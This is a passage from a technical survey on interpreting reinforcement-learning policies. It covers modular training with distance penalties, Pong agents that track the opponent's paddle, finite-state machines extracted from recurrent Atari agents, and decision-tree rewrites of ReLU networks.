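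The idea comes from brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023 for networks that fit formulas or classify data. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarizes their method as an L1 penalty, a penalty on the distance between connected neurons, and neuron swapping. Soligo and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, applied the method to a policy and automated the search for modules.

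### A price for long connections

The method gives every neuron a position in a plane. Layers lie one unit apart, and the neurons of each layer start out evenly spaced on a line of length 1. A connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer has length

d_ij = √((x_j − x_i)² + 1),

which lies between 1 and √2. Training adds this penalty to the policy's loss:

λ · Σ log((d_ij − d_s)|w_ij| + 1)

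The constant d_s sets how strongly the penalty depends on connection length. Soligo and colleagues chose 0.95, so the factor in front of |w| is 0.05 for the shortest connections and 0.46 for the longest. A weight of 1 adds 0.05 to the penalty on the shortest connection and 0.38 on the longest, almost eight times as much. With d_s = 1 the shortest connections would carry no penalty, and networks trained that way ended up with a large number of them.

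Ignoring distances, the L1 penalty is 2 for both a pair of weights of 1 and a single weight of 2, so L1 favors neither. The logarithmic penalty, log(|w| + 1), is 2 · log 2 = 1.39 for the pair and log 3 = 1.10 for the single weight, so training can lower the penalty by moving all the weight onto one connection. The slope of this penalty is 1/(|w| + 1), which pulls a weight near zero about five times as hard as a weight of 4. Large weights therefore shrink less than they would under L1.

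This effect is weaker once the penalty includes the distances again. One weight of 2 is penalized 14 percent less than two weights of 1 on the longest connections, but only 2 percent less on the shortest. Even so, at the same return, networks trained with the logarithm had better separated modules than networks trained with L1.

### Moving neurons and cutting weights

Neurons start at arbitrary positions, so an important connection may be long and therefore heavily penalized. At regular intervals, the training program ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It tries swapping each of the top ten with every other neuron in the layer and keeps the swap that lowers the penalty most. Neurons keep their weights when they move, so a swap changes how heavily those weights are penalized but not what the network computes. Inputs and outputs can move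 too, and they ended up ordered by function, with the horizontal coordinates near the actions "left" and "right".

The penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength between 20 and 30 percent of the way through training, when the agent has learned something worth preserving. After 4 million frames, the program removes every weight smaller than 1 percent of the largest in its layer, and every hidden neuron whose total weight falls below the same threshold. The agent then trains for another 2 million frames without the penalty, with the removed weights held at zero. This fine-tuning improved the return without making the modules less separate. Soligo and colleagues penalised only the actor and left the critic dense.

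### Finding the modules automatically

In a small network a person can see the modules in a drawing. To find them automatically, Soligo and colleagues began with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in networks. It starts with every neuron in a group of its own and moves neurons between groups as long as this raises the score

Q = (1/2m) · Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m),

where the sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same group. A_ij is the size of the weight between two neurons, k_i is the total weight at neuron i, and m is the total weight in the network. The second term is the weight to expect between i and j if connections fell at random. The algorithm then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

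The random baseline assumes that any two neurons could connect, but in a layered network only neurons in neighbouring layers can. For example, a chain of four neurons, one per layer, joined by weights of 1, scores Q = 0 as a single module and 1/6 when split in the middle. The algorithm therefore splits it, even though it is a single path from input to output. If all four neurons were connected to one another, the same split would score −1/6 and the algorithm would keep them together. An input often feeds many neurons, and the algorithm also tends to put these dense first-layer connections in one group, although they belong to different modules.

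Soligo and colleagues therefore leave the inputs out at first and later assign each to the group with which it has the strongest connections. They then merge groups, guided by two scores. The first is isolation, the share of a module's weight that stays inside it:

isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

A module with internal weights totalling 9 and a weight of 1 crossing its border has an isolation of 0.9. The network's isolation is the average over its modules, or 0 if it has only one module.

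The second score measures whether connected neurons also behave alike. The program records all activations over 10,000 episodes, computes the correlation between every pair of neurons, and runs Louvain on these correlations. It compares the resulting groups with the weight-based grouping using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. In each round, it merges the two neighbouring groups whose merger most increases the sum of the scores, and it stops when no merger increases the sum.

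At the strongest penalty, this procedure gave an average isolation of 0.95 and an average match with activations of 0.83 over three tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.38 for plain Louvain. Much of that gain comes from the merging step, which maximises the same two scores. Merging two groups also tends to raise isolation by itself, because the weights between them become internal. The trend with the penalty is better evidence, since the full procedure gave an isolation of only 0.78 and a match of 0.24 at the weakest penalty listed.

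### One module for each axis

Soligo and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4-by-4 grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal on another 4-by-4 grid with three moving obstacles. A third task put obstacles in a 3-by-3-by-2 space. The agent received each object's coordinates relative to itself rather than an image, and the actor had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. An agent earned 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return was also its success rate.

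As the penalty grew, the networks split into one module per axis of movement. One module took the horizontal coordinates and controlled "left" and "right", and the other took the vertical coordinates and controlled "up" and "down". The later layers separated first, while the modules still shared inputs. In the obstacle tasks, the modules eventually became fully independent. In the key task, both kept using the input that identifies the correct key, because neither can steer towards the target without it.

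At the point where modules emerged, return had fallen by 11.4 percent in the flat obstacle task and 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 percent in the key task. These networks had 89 to 96.5 percent fewer parameters than unpenalised ones.

The geometry of the tasks probably explains much of the difference in return. An agent heading for a goal needs only the goal's horizontal coordinate to decide between left and right. But an obstacle one column to the right blocks a move to the right only if it is also in the agent's row, so a module that receives only one of the obstacle's coordinates cannot avoid it. Soligo and colleagues found that stronger penalties made the networks rely more on information about the goal and less on information about obstacles, until they used only the goal's coordinates. Splitting the policy by axis therefore simplified the agent's task as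 well as its network.

The input format also made this split easy to learn, because the coordinates were already separated by axis. An agent that plays from images would first have to work out where things are, and both axes might share that computation.

### Disabling and reversing a module

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found in small artificial networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee that separate groups of neurons specialise in different functions. Soligo and colleagues therefore changed each module's weights in trained networks and observed the agent for 10,000 episodes. They disabled a module by setting its parameters to −50 and reversed it by flipping the signs of its parameters.

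| Network | Module | Actions on its axis: intact | Disabled | Reversed | Return: intact | Disabled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | forward/backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | 83.7% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | left/right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 97.0% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 3D obstacles, λ = 0.06 | up/down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 89.6% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
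| Key, λ = 0.12 | up/down | 51.0% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Key, λ = 0.12 | left/right | 49.0% | 3.0% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Key, λ = 0.02 | up/down | 50.1% | 4.8% | 78.4% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Key, λ = 0.02 | left/right | 49.9% | 28.0% | 17.9% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In the two more heavily penalised networks, disabling a module nearly stopped movement along its axis, and reversing it made the agent move along that axis almost all the time. In the key task with λ = 0.12, an agent with a reversed up/down module took 98.6 percent of its steps up or down, and about one such step in 100 ended the episode in failure. Episodes in these tasks end after 100 steps, so the agent was probably pushing against a wall until it reached that limit.

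The lightly penalised network separated its functions less well. Disabling its left/right module reduced left and right moves by less than half, and reversing the module reduced them further. In the other networks, a reversed module dominated the choice of moves.

Soligo and colleagues did not compare the modules with random groups of weights of the same size. The modules partly serve as controls for one another, since the same kind of change affected a different axis each time. But each module includes the output neurons for its own actions, and setting the weights into an output neuron to −50 will usually suppress that action whatever the rest of the module computes. The disabling test is therefore weak evidence about the hidden neurons. The connections are stronger evidence. Where two modules share no weights, we know without an experiment that the vertical coordinates cannot change the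 network's scores for "left" and "right".

They also report that, in the obstacle tasks, disabling a module did not increase the share of actions that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules still make sound decisions. However, this measures failures per action rather than per episode. In the three-dimensional network, disabling the forward/backward module increased the average episode from under 3 steps to about 25, and the share of episodes that failed from 23 to 60 percent. Some failures are unavoidable for an agent that can hardly move along one axis, so neither failure rate shows how well the other two modules worked.

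### Thirty-seven parameters and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. Soligo and colleagues built a version in which the policy receives six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. With two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the unpenalised policy has 435 parameters. A penalised policy with 37 parameters reached 21 points in every game. It formed a single module because the paddle moves along only one axis.

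The network is small enough to draw on a page, and the drawing showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's paddle. The agent doesn't need this input to meet the ball. However, the computer opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. An agent can position its own paddle by copying the opponent's, but it will miss the ball if the opponent starts to play differently.

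*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) had already demonstrated the flaw in agents that play Atari Pong. Its agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, which kept playing invisibly, the scores of both the tree agents and ordinary convolutional agents fell to the level of random play.

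Earlier work had come close to identifying the problem that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) mapped which parts of the screen affected a strong Pong agent and concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) trained agents that often beat an opponent that always followed the ball. The same agents did no better than random against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only when the ball was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as a clue to the ball's position.

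The flaw is hard to see in ordinary games because the two explanations predict almost the same moves. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A surrogate fitted only to ordinary games, such as a state machine extracted from a Pong agent, could therefore use either the ball or the paddle, like the lamp in the corridor example, and still match the agent's actions. Importance maps did not reveal the flaw either, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays for the right reasons.

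Hiding the opponent's paddle also produces a screen that the agent never saw in training, and that alone might confuse it. A variant called LazyEnemy avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible. It edits the game's memory so that the paddle freezes whenever the ball is moving towards the agent (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The paddle's position then no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs to know it. Performance dropped in this variant too.

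Similar failures are common in other Atari games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on modified versions of 15 games, one per game and most of them simplified. The most robust ordinary deep agent lost more than half its performance in 10 of the games, whereas people maintained or improved theirs in 13. These drops show that the agents relied on something that had changed, but the drops alone don't identify it. In Pong, the decision tree and the frozen paddle together give much more specific evidence of what the agent relied on.

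Why agents use the paddle when they could use the ball is less clear. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers on the Atari screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal. Consistent with this, Neuwirth and Riley found that an agent trained with a larger ball learned to play well enough to compete with people. But the policies of Soligo and colleagues received the ball's exact coordinates and still relied on the paddle. The penalty may have contributed. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the logarithm gives a smaller penalty for putting all the weight on one of them than for dividing it, and which input keeps the weight may be partly a matter of chance. The 37-parameter network therefore shows that a policy can win through the paddle, but not how much the 435-parameter version would have depended on it. The evidence that dense agents depend on the paddle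 comes from the games with a hidden or frozen opponent.

Both studies remedied this by removing information about the opponent from the inputs. Delfosse and colleagues' agents could then play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. Soligo and colleagues retrained without the opponent's position and could still obtain policies that won every game.

### Modules that training put there

A network trained with this penalty is itself the policy that acts, so its diagram doesn't have to be checked against another network, as a surrogate's does. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about a dense agent trained on the same task. In the MiniGrid experiments, networks trained without the penalty had much less isolated modules than any penalised network, so the clear division by axis was largely a result of the method. A dense agent might combine the axes, especially to avoid obstacles.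 The structure also varied between runs. In the key task, some networks had two modules with two actions each, while in others one action lost all its connections, and the agent chose it only when the remaining actions scored low enough.

Input masks from magnitude pruning have a similar limit, since they show which inputs a retrained agent can do without. A distance penalty can be useful to someone who can choose how to train a policy and accepts some loss of return, but it is much less useful for explaining an existing agent.

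Stronger sparsity does not always make a network easier to interpret. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, trained image autoencoders with sparse dictionaries of 8,192 neurons on synthetic pictures and gradually cut the number active on each image from 500 to 50. On the more complex of two datasets, coloured 3D shapes, 62.7 percent of the neurons ended up dead, meaning they almost never activated. The number of specialised neurons, which carried a lot of information about a single property such as floor colour, fell from 905 to 328. An L1 penalty left 90.6 percent of neurons dead and 86 specialised.

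Roy and colleagues describe this as a collapse of interpretability, but the result only partly applies to policies. They made activations sparse, while Soligo and colleagues made weights sparse. Roy's images vary in only six properties, so thousands of neurons could die without any property being lost. In a pruned policy, dead neurons are an advantage because the program deletes them, which leaves less to explain. The more relevant finding is that the autoencoders reconstructed the images about equally well even as specialised neurons disappeared, so reconstruction quality, like the returns of pruned agents, did not measure interpretability.

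## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent Atari agents

One way to explain an existing recurrent agent is to fit a finite-state machine to it. Both update a memory with each observation, but the machine's memory can take only finitely many values. Researchers have extracted such machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s, mostly from networks trained to recognise formal languages. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended the method to policies and applied it to six Atari games, where some of the machines had only three states. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, re-examined such machines and argued that the small versions had obscured how the agents made decisions.

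### Moore machines

A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each labelled with one action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. At each step, the machine receives an observation, moves to the next state and performs that state's action. In a hypothetical example, an agent walks down a corridor with closed doors, presses a button at each one and waits for the door to open.

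| State | Action | Next state if a closed door is ahead | Next state if the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | walk | B | A |
| B | press button | C | C |
| C | wait | C | A |

In front of a closed door, the machine presses the button if it was in state A and waits if it was in state C, so it uses memory as well as the observation. States A and C are decision points, meaning the next state depends on the observation. State B isn't one, because it always leads to C.

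Two special cases matter for the Atari results. If all three rows listed the same next states, each observation would always lead to the same action, so the machine would need no memory. If the two columns of next states were identical, the next state would not depend on the observation, and the machine would follow a fixed sequence of actions, called an open-loop policy.

### Quantised bottleneck insertion

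At each step, the agents of Koul and colleagues compute a vector of features f from the screen with four convolutional layers and use it to update a memory vector h of 32 numbers. The action depends on h. To turn such a network into a Moore machine, they make both vectors discrete:

1. Run the trained agent and record f and h at every step. For more varied data, let the agent play normally for a random number of steps, and then make it choose a random action 30 percent of the time.
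2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the memory vectors. Each encoder rounds every entry of its code to −1, 0 or 1.
3. Splice both autoencoders into the network, so that the later computation receives only the reconstructions.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the spliced network to reproduce the original network's action probabilities. This was more stable than training it to reproduce only the chosen action.
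5. Run the spliced network again. Every distinct memory code becomes a state, every distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, and the recorded transitions fill in the table.

Before rounding, each entry of the code passes through

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x).

Like tanh, φ runs from −1 to 1, but its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Tanh is steepest at zero, which makes it hard for training to keep an entry close enough to zero to round to it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient through that step as if no rounding had happened.

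A memory code with 64 entries has 3⁶⁴ possible values, about 3 × 10³⁰, but only the codes that occur count as states, and for Pong there were about 380.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks whose correct machine they knew. In each task, an agent has to name which of four hidden modes it is currently in. In "Amnesia" the agent needs only the current observation, in "Blind" the observations are useless and it has to count steps, and in "Tracker" it has to use the observation and count steps. They tried four combinations of code sizes on each task and, after removing redundant states, recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Tracker with the smallest codes, which gave 50 states instead of 10 and a score of 0.98 out of 1.

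They also extracted machines from networks that recognise formal languages. For strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, an 8-entry code gave 115 states and a 16-entry code gave the correct four. Reconstruction errors can therefore add states to the extracted machine, so its size depends on the autoencoder as well as on the agent's memory.

### First readings of the Atari machines

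The machines from Atari agents had hundreds or thousands of states, so Koul and colleagues applied a standard minimisation algorithm, which merges states that behave alike. They also merged observation symbols with identical effects. These are their results with 64 entries in the memory code and 100 in the feature code:

| Game | Original score | Score after splicing | Score after fine-tuning | States before and after minimisation | Symbols before and after minimisation |
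|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 |

With other code sizes, the Pong machine shrank to three states, one for each action. Each observation symbol led to the same state regardless of the previous state, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong agent needed no memory. The Freeway agent always moved up, as did Norton's frozen Freeway agents. The Bowling agent played an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. The machines for the other three games used both memory and observations.

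In Bowling, every screen had the same feature code even before minimisation, so the rest of the network received no information about the game. The agent still scored 60 without fine-tuning, which is strong evidence that it could reach that score using only its memory.

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from poor reconstruction in rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The spliced network did not press it and waited until time ran out. This one mistake hardly affects fidelity averaged over visited states, but it kept the agent from playing the rest of the game.

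### What minimisation merges

Minimisation preserves a machine's actions but can merge states that mean different things. Suppose the corridor agent had one set of states for the way to a treasure and another for the way back, and behaved the same in both directions. Minimisation would merge the two sets, and the state would no longer show whether the agent had found the treasure. Danesh and colleagues found such mergers in their Atari machines. In MsPacman, one decision point of the minimal machine covered both a frame with a ghost right next to Pac-Man and a frame in which no ghost threatened him.

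Minimisation can also create decision points. One of their Boxing machines was a chain of 1,274 states with no decision points, but its minimal version had 19 states, all of them decision points. This probably happens because most of the transition table is empty. Koul and colleagues' Pong table, with 380 states and 374 symbols, has 142,120 cells, and a game that hardly varies fills few of them. The algorithm that both papers cite was designed for tables with missing entries, and it can merge two states as long as no recorded transition conflicts with the merger.

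Suppose an agent sees observations 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and responds with up, up, down and stay. Before minimisation, the machine is a chain of four states that needs no observations. Merging the two "up" states gives a three-state machine in which the observation alone determines the action. Both machines reproduce the record perfectly, but the first suggests that the agent plays from memory and the second that it has no use for memory. In Koul and colleagues' Pong data, almost every state had its own observation symbol, so the conclusion that the agent needed no memory may reflect the minimisation more than the agent.

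In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft from varying starts, one full machine scored 180.4 and its minimal version 165, while the other scored 204.9 and its minimal version 147. Equivalent machines would differ only by chance, so these scores are some evidence that the minimal machines differ from the full ones outside the recorded play. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), which learns automata from robot trajectories, uses queries to look for missing transitions and adds states when it finds a counterexample.

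### Deleting branches

Danesh and colleagues simplified the drawing of the full machine without changing the machine's behavior. They replaced each run of states without a branch with a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent goes through only once, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapsed the phases at the start and end of an episode in which actions have no effect. The states that remain in the drawing are the decision points.

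To find what separates two branches, they took an observation o₁ that leads to one and an observation o₂ that leads to the other. For every entry of the feature code that differs between o₁ and o₂, they computed how much each pixel contributes to the difference f(o₁) − f(o₂), where f is now the entry's value before rounding. They used integrated gradients, a standard method that follows the gradient of f along a path from o₂ to o₁ and gives contributions that add up exactly to this difference. Averaging the results gives a map of the pixels that lead the machine to one branch rather than the other.

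In Atari, the maps often showed branches that depended on tiny differences between nearly identical frames, and the machine looked much the same after either branch. Danesh and colleagues suspected that many decisions made no difference to the score. To test this, they deleted branches one at a time at each decision point, starting with the least used. After each deletion, they redirected the machine to the most used branch and ran it in the game. They kept the deletion if the score did not fall by more than a set tolerance.

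The table shows results for the larger codes on the Atari games, the smaller codes on Cart-Pole and Acrobot, and both sizes on LunarLander.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points left | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
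| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| SeaQuest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Cart-Pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| LunarLander, smaller codes | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |
| LunarLander, larger codes | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score, leaving an open-loop policy. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with agents trained by R2D2, a stronger algorithm whose SeaQuest agents scored more than 380,000 points, and again no decision point remained.

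The scores before deletion are those of the extracted machines, which may play Breakout much worse than the original network. Koul and colleagues' Breakout network scored 773, while their machines scored at most 423. If the new network was about as strong as theirs, a fixed sequence that scores 404 reproduces only part of its performance.

In Pong, the agent won each point with nearly the same shot. The simplified drawing had one decision point, which the agent reached once per round before entering one of three loops. (The table counts two decision points, perhaps because it includes the start-up phase, as it does for MsPacman.) Danesh and colleagues compared two frames that led to different loops and found them almost identical. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball started in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, which was enough to send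 the agent into a different loop. With all but one loop deleted, the agent still won 21 points.

### Information used and information needed

The Pong agent used the ball's starting position to choose its actions, but it scored just as well without that information. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop according to whether the temperature is an odd or an even number.

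An experimenter can test whether an agent uses an observation by changing it and checking whether the actions change, and whether the agent needs it by removing access to it and checking whether the return falls. Importance maps show only whether an agent uses an observation. In this case the agent does not track the ball in order to hit it, so a map that highlights the ball could mislead. The drawing of the 37-parameter Pong policy likewise showed that the policy used the opponent's paddle but did not establish that it needed to.

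Deleting a branch tests whether it is needed only under the conditions of the test. These Atari games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already warned that an agent can reach high scores in such games by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. If the agent also always picks its most probable action, replaying the actions of one episode must earn the same score. It is therefore unsurprising that an open-loop policy with the full score exists. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but point out that nothing forced the networks to learn such a policy, and that most of their machines did branch on observations. They found that these branches could be removed without lowering the score, even though the machine then took a path that the agent would not have taken at that moment.

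A machine without decision points may still come from an agent that depends on the screen. A branch appears only if the agent reaches the same state twice and sees different observations. In the 1,274-state Boxing machine, nearly every state had its own observation symbol, so the record doesn't show what the agent would have done if the opponent had stood somewhere else. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the frames or disturb the game, for example with sticky actions. Whether a branch appears also depends on the autoencoder. With smaller codes, the Pong machine had no decision points and still won 21 points.

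In the control tasks, where episodes start from varying positions, some observations were necessary. The pruned Cart-Pole machine switches between pushing left and pushing right, mainly according to the pole's angular velocity and angle. Vischer and colleagues' pruned agents kept the same two inputs. In Acrobot, the machine relied most on the sine of the first joint's angle and the velocity of the second joint, whereas the pruned agents had lost all their sine and cosine inputs.

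In LunarLander, more than 90 percent of the decision points remained. At the first, the craft's horizontal and vertical velocity determined which engine fired. At most others, the distance to the ground had the most influence. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions this way, but a machine with 184 or 230 decision points was too large to give a short description of the policy.

### Random games

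The method failed on Atari games with random disturbances. Some states recurred across episodes, but most appeared in only one, and the machines became too large and disconnected to analyse. Danesh and colleagues offer two explanations. The method may be inadequate, and better quantisation or better reductions would reveal a simpler structure. Or the machines may be accurate, in which case the agent would store a large number of fixed action patterns and respond to a new observation with the pattern that fits it best.

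The experiments do not show which explanation is right. If the second is, no improvement in extraction will produce a small machine, and researchers would have to train agents differently. The method is suspect partly because a Moore machine treats each memory code as a single indivisible state. An agent that tracks ten independent yes-or-no facts needs up to 1,024 states, even though a list of ten facts is easy to read. Only a few combinations of these facts occur in a deterministic game, but random disturbances keep producing new ones. The problem would be worse for an agent with memory spread over a grid, such as the recurrent Sokoban agent discussed later.

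### Later extractions

Later researchers extracted machines mainly to verify them. If the environment's transition probabilities are known, a program can compute a finite-state controller's expected return exactly, but can only estimate a recurrent network's return by simulation. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) extracted controllers from recurrent networks to compute the controllers' worst-case performance when the probabilities are uncertain. They trained the networks to imitate computed policies instead of using reinforcement learning.

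Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning on planning problems with chance events and incomplete observations. They name three weaknesses of the quantised bottleneck. Rounding each entry separately makes the number of possible memory states grow exponentially with the length of the code, the memory cannot change at random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. They replace the bottleneck with a new network whose memory is always one of N nodes, where the experimenter sets N. They train it to predict the original agent's actions, using a smooth approximation to random choice that becomes sharper as training continues.

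Three-node controllers kept most of the return in all seven single-model problems. In an interception task, the controller succeeded with probability 0.99, compared with 1.00 for the original network. In a drone task, the probabilities were 0.58 and 0.61. In a harder setting, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of a task, the gap between controller and network widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the same surrogate keep a continuous memory, it matched the original network, which shows that the gap came from the limit on memory rather than from the surrogate's training.

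These results suggest that randomness alone doesn't rule out a small memory, which gives some support to the first explanation for the failure in Atari. But the observations in these problems are symbols from a model rather than images, and a controller with few nodes can still be hard to read. In one task with about 158,000 possible observations, a three-node controller has up to 474,000 node-observation pairs, each with its own action probabilities. The surrogate also learns only from observations and actions, so its nodes need not correspond to anything in the original network's memory. The verified return is guaranteed only for the controller, so anyone who wants that guarantee has to deploy the controller instead of the network.

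An agent trained by reinforcement learning may also never learn the state machine its task calls for. In the preprint *When Does Reward Teach State?*, independent researcher Allchin (2026) trained recurrent agents to steer hidden automata into an accepting state. The agents saw every symbol but never the automaton's state, which they could have worked out from the symbols. Allchin used linear probes to test whether the networks represented the state. The failures were concentrated among permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. Agents failed the probe test on 86 of 103 such automata. Most of those agents also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without representing the state.

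Koul and colleagues tested extraction on a language in this class, the strings with even numbers of 0s and 1s. Their network was fully accurate, but they had trained it by imitation. The test therefore shows that extraction can recover a machine that a network has learned, but not that an agent trained by reward would learn that machine.

The most complete extractions also come from imitation. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers on records of an expert's observations and actions, but not its internal states. The tasks were addition, multiplication and the simulation of other programs. In one version of the controller, each weight column holds the probabilities of the possible next states, and choosing the most probable state in each column gives a discrete machine. They proved that the extracted machines carry out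 the intended algorithms on inputs of any length, whereas the evidence for the Atari machines came only from recorded games. To extend the proofs to the neural controllers, they needed further assumptions, which they could support only with experiments.

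## Decision trees that copy a policy from its inputs

When an agent's action depends only on the current observation, a surrogate needs no memory, and researchers usually choose a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs to reach an action. They can make an exact copy by rewriting the network's arithmetic as a tree, or an approximate one by fitting a tree to examples of the network's choices.

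### Rewriting a ReLU network as a tree

An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, and an active one passes on its sum unchanged. For a given set of active neurons, the network's output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A tree can test which neurons are active and then apply the weighted sum and constant for that set.

Take a policy with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
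h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

The agent goes right if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0, and left otherwise.

| Active neurons | Value of h₁ − 2h₂ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | left |
| only h₁ | x₁ − x₂, which is positive | right |
| only h₂ | −2(x₂ − 0.5), which is negative | left |
| both | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 | right if x₁ > 3x₂ − 1, otherwise left |

The agent always goes left when h₁ is inactive, so the tree needs only three tests. It goes left if x₁ is not above x₂. Otherwise, it goes right if x₂ is at most 0.5, and if x₂ is above 0.5, it goes right only if x₁ exceeds 3x₂ − 1. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, for example, the network computes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and goes right, and the tree does the same because 0.9 exceeds 0.8.

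Orfanos and Lelis (2023) automated this translation in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* and proved that the tree and the network give the same output for every input. The tree is oblique and has one level per neuron. If there are more than two actions, further tests find the largest output. The tree therefore has perfect fidelity on changed states as well as visited ones. For the agent that weighed both the wall and the lamp, the tree would include the weight on the lamp, which cannot be inferred from the visited states.

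### How the tree grows

A network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active neurons, which is 64 for six neurons, 4.3 billion for 32, and about 10¹⁵⁴ for two layers of 256. The actual number is often lower because geometry limits which patterns can occur. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron is active on one side of a straight line in the plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that the average number of patterns in an untrained network is far below the maximum, and its experiments suggest that this remains true throughout training.

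Even a small exact tree can contain more numbers than the network it came from. For example, a policy network that computes six motor commands from 17 inputs through one layer of six neurons has 150 parameters. Its tree can have 64 leaves, each with six formulas of 18 numbers, or 6,912 numbers in the leaves alone.

Orfanos and Lelis kept their trees small by training policies with only six neurons, alongside a much larger critic that they didn't need to translate. They also trained policies with 32 neurons and deleted every branch that the agent did not reach. Over 100 episodes, these agents used about 190 to 5,000 patterns, depending on the task. The larger policies had higher average returns in most tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average return was 11,428 with 32 neurons and 7,741 with six.

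After unreached branches are deleted, the copy is exact only for the patterns that remain. Suppose the agent in the worked example never met a state with x₂ above 0.5. The shortened tree would be "go right if x₁ is above x₂" and would omit h₂. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.7, the network would go left, but the shortened tree would go right.

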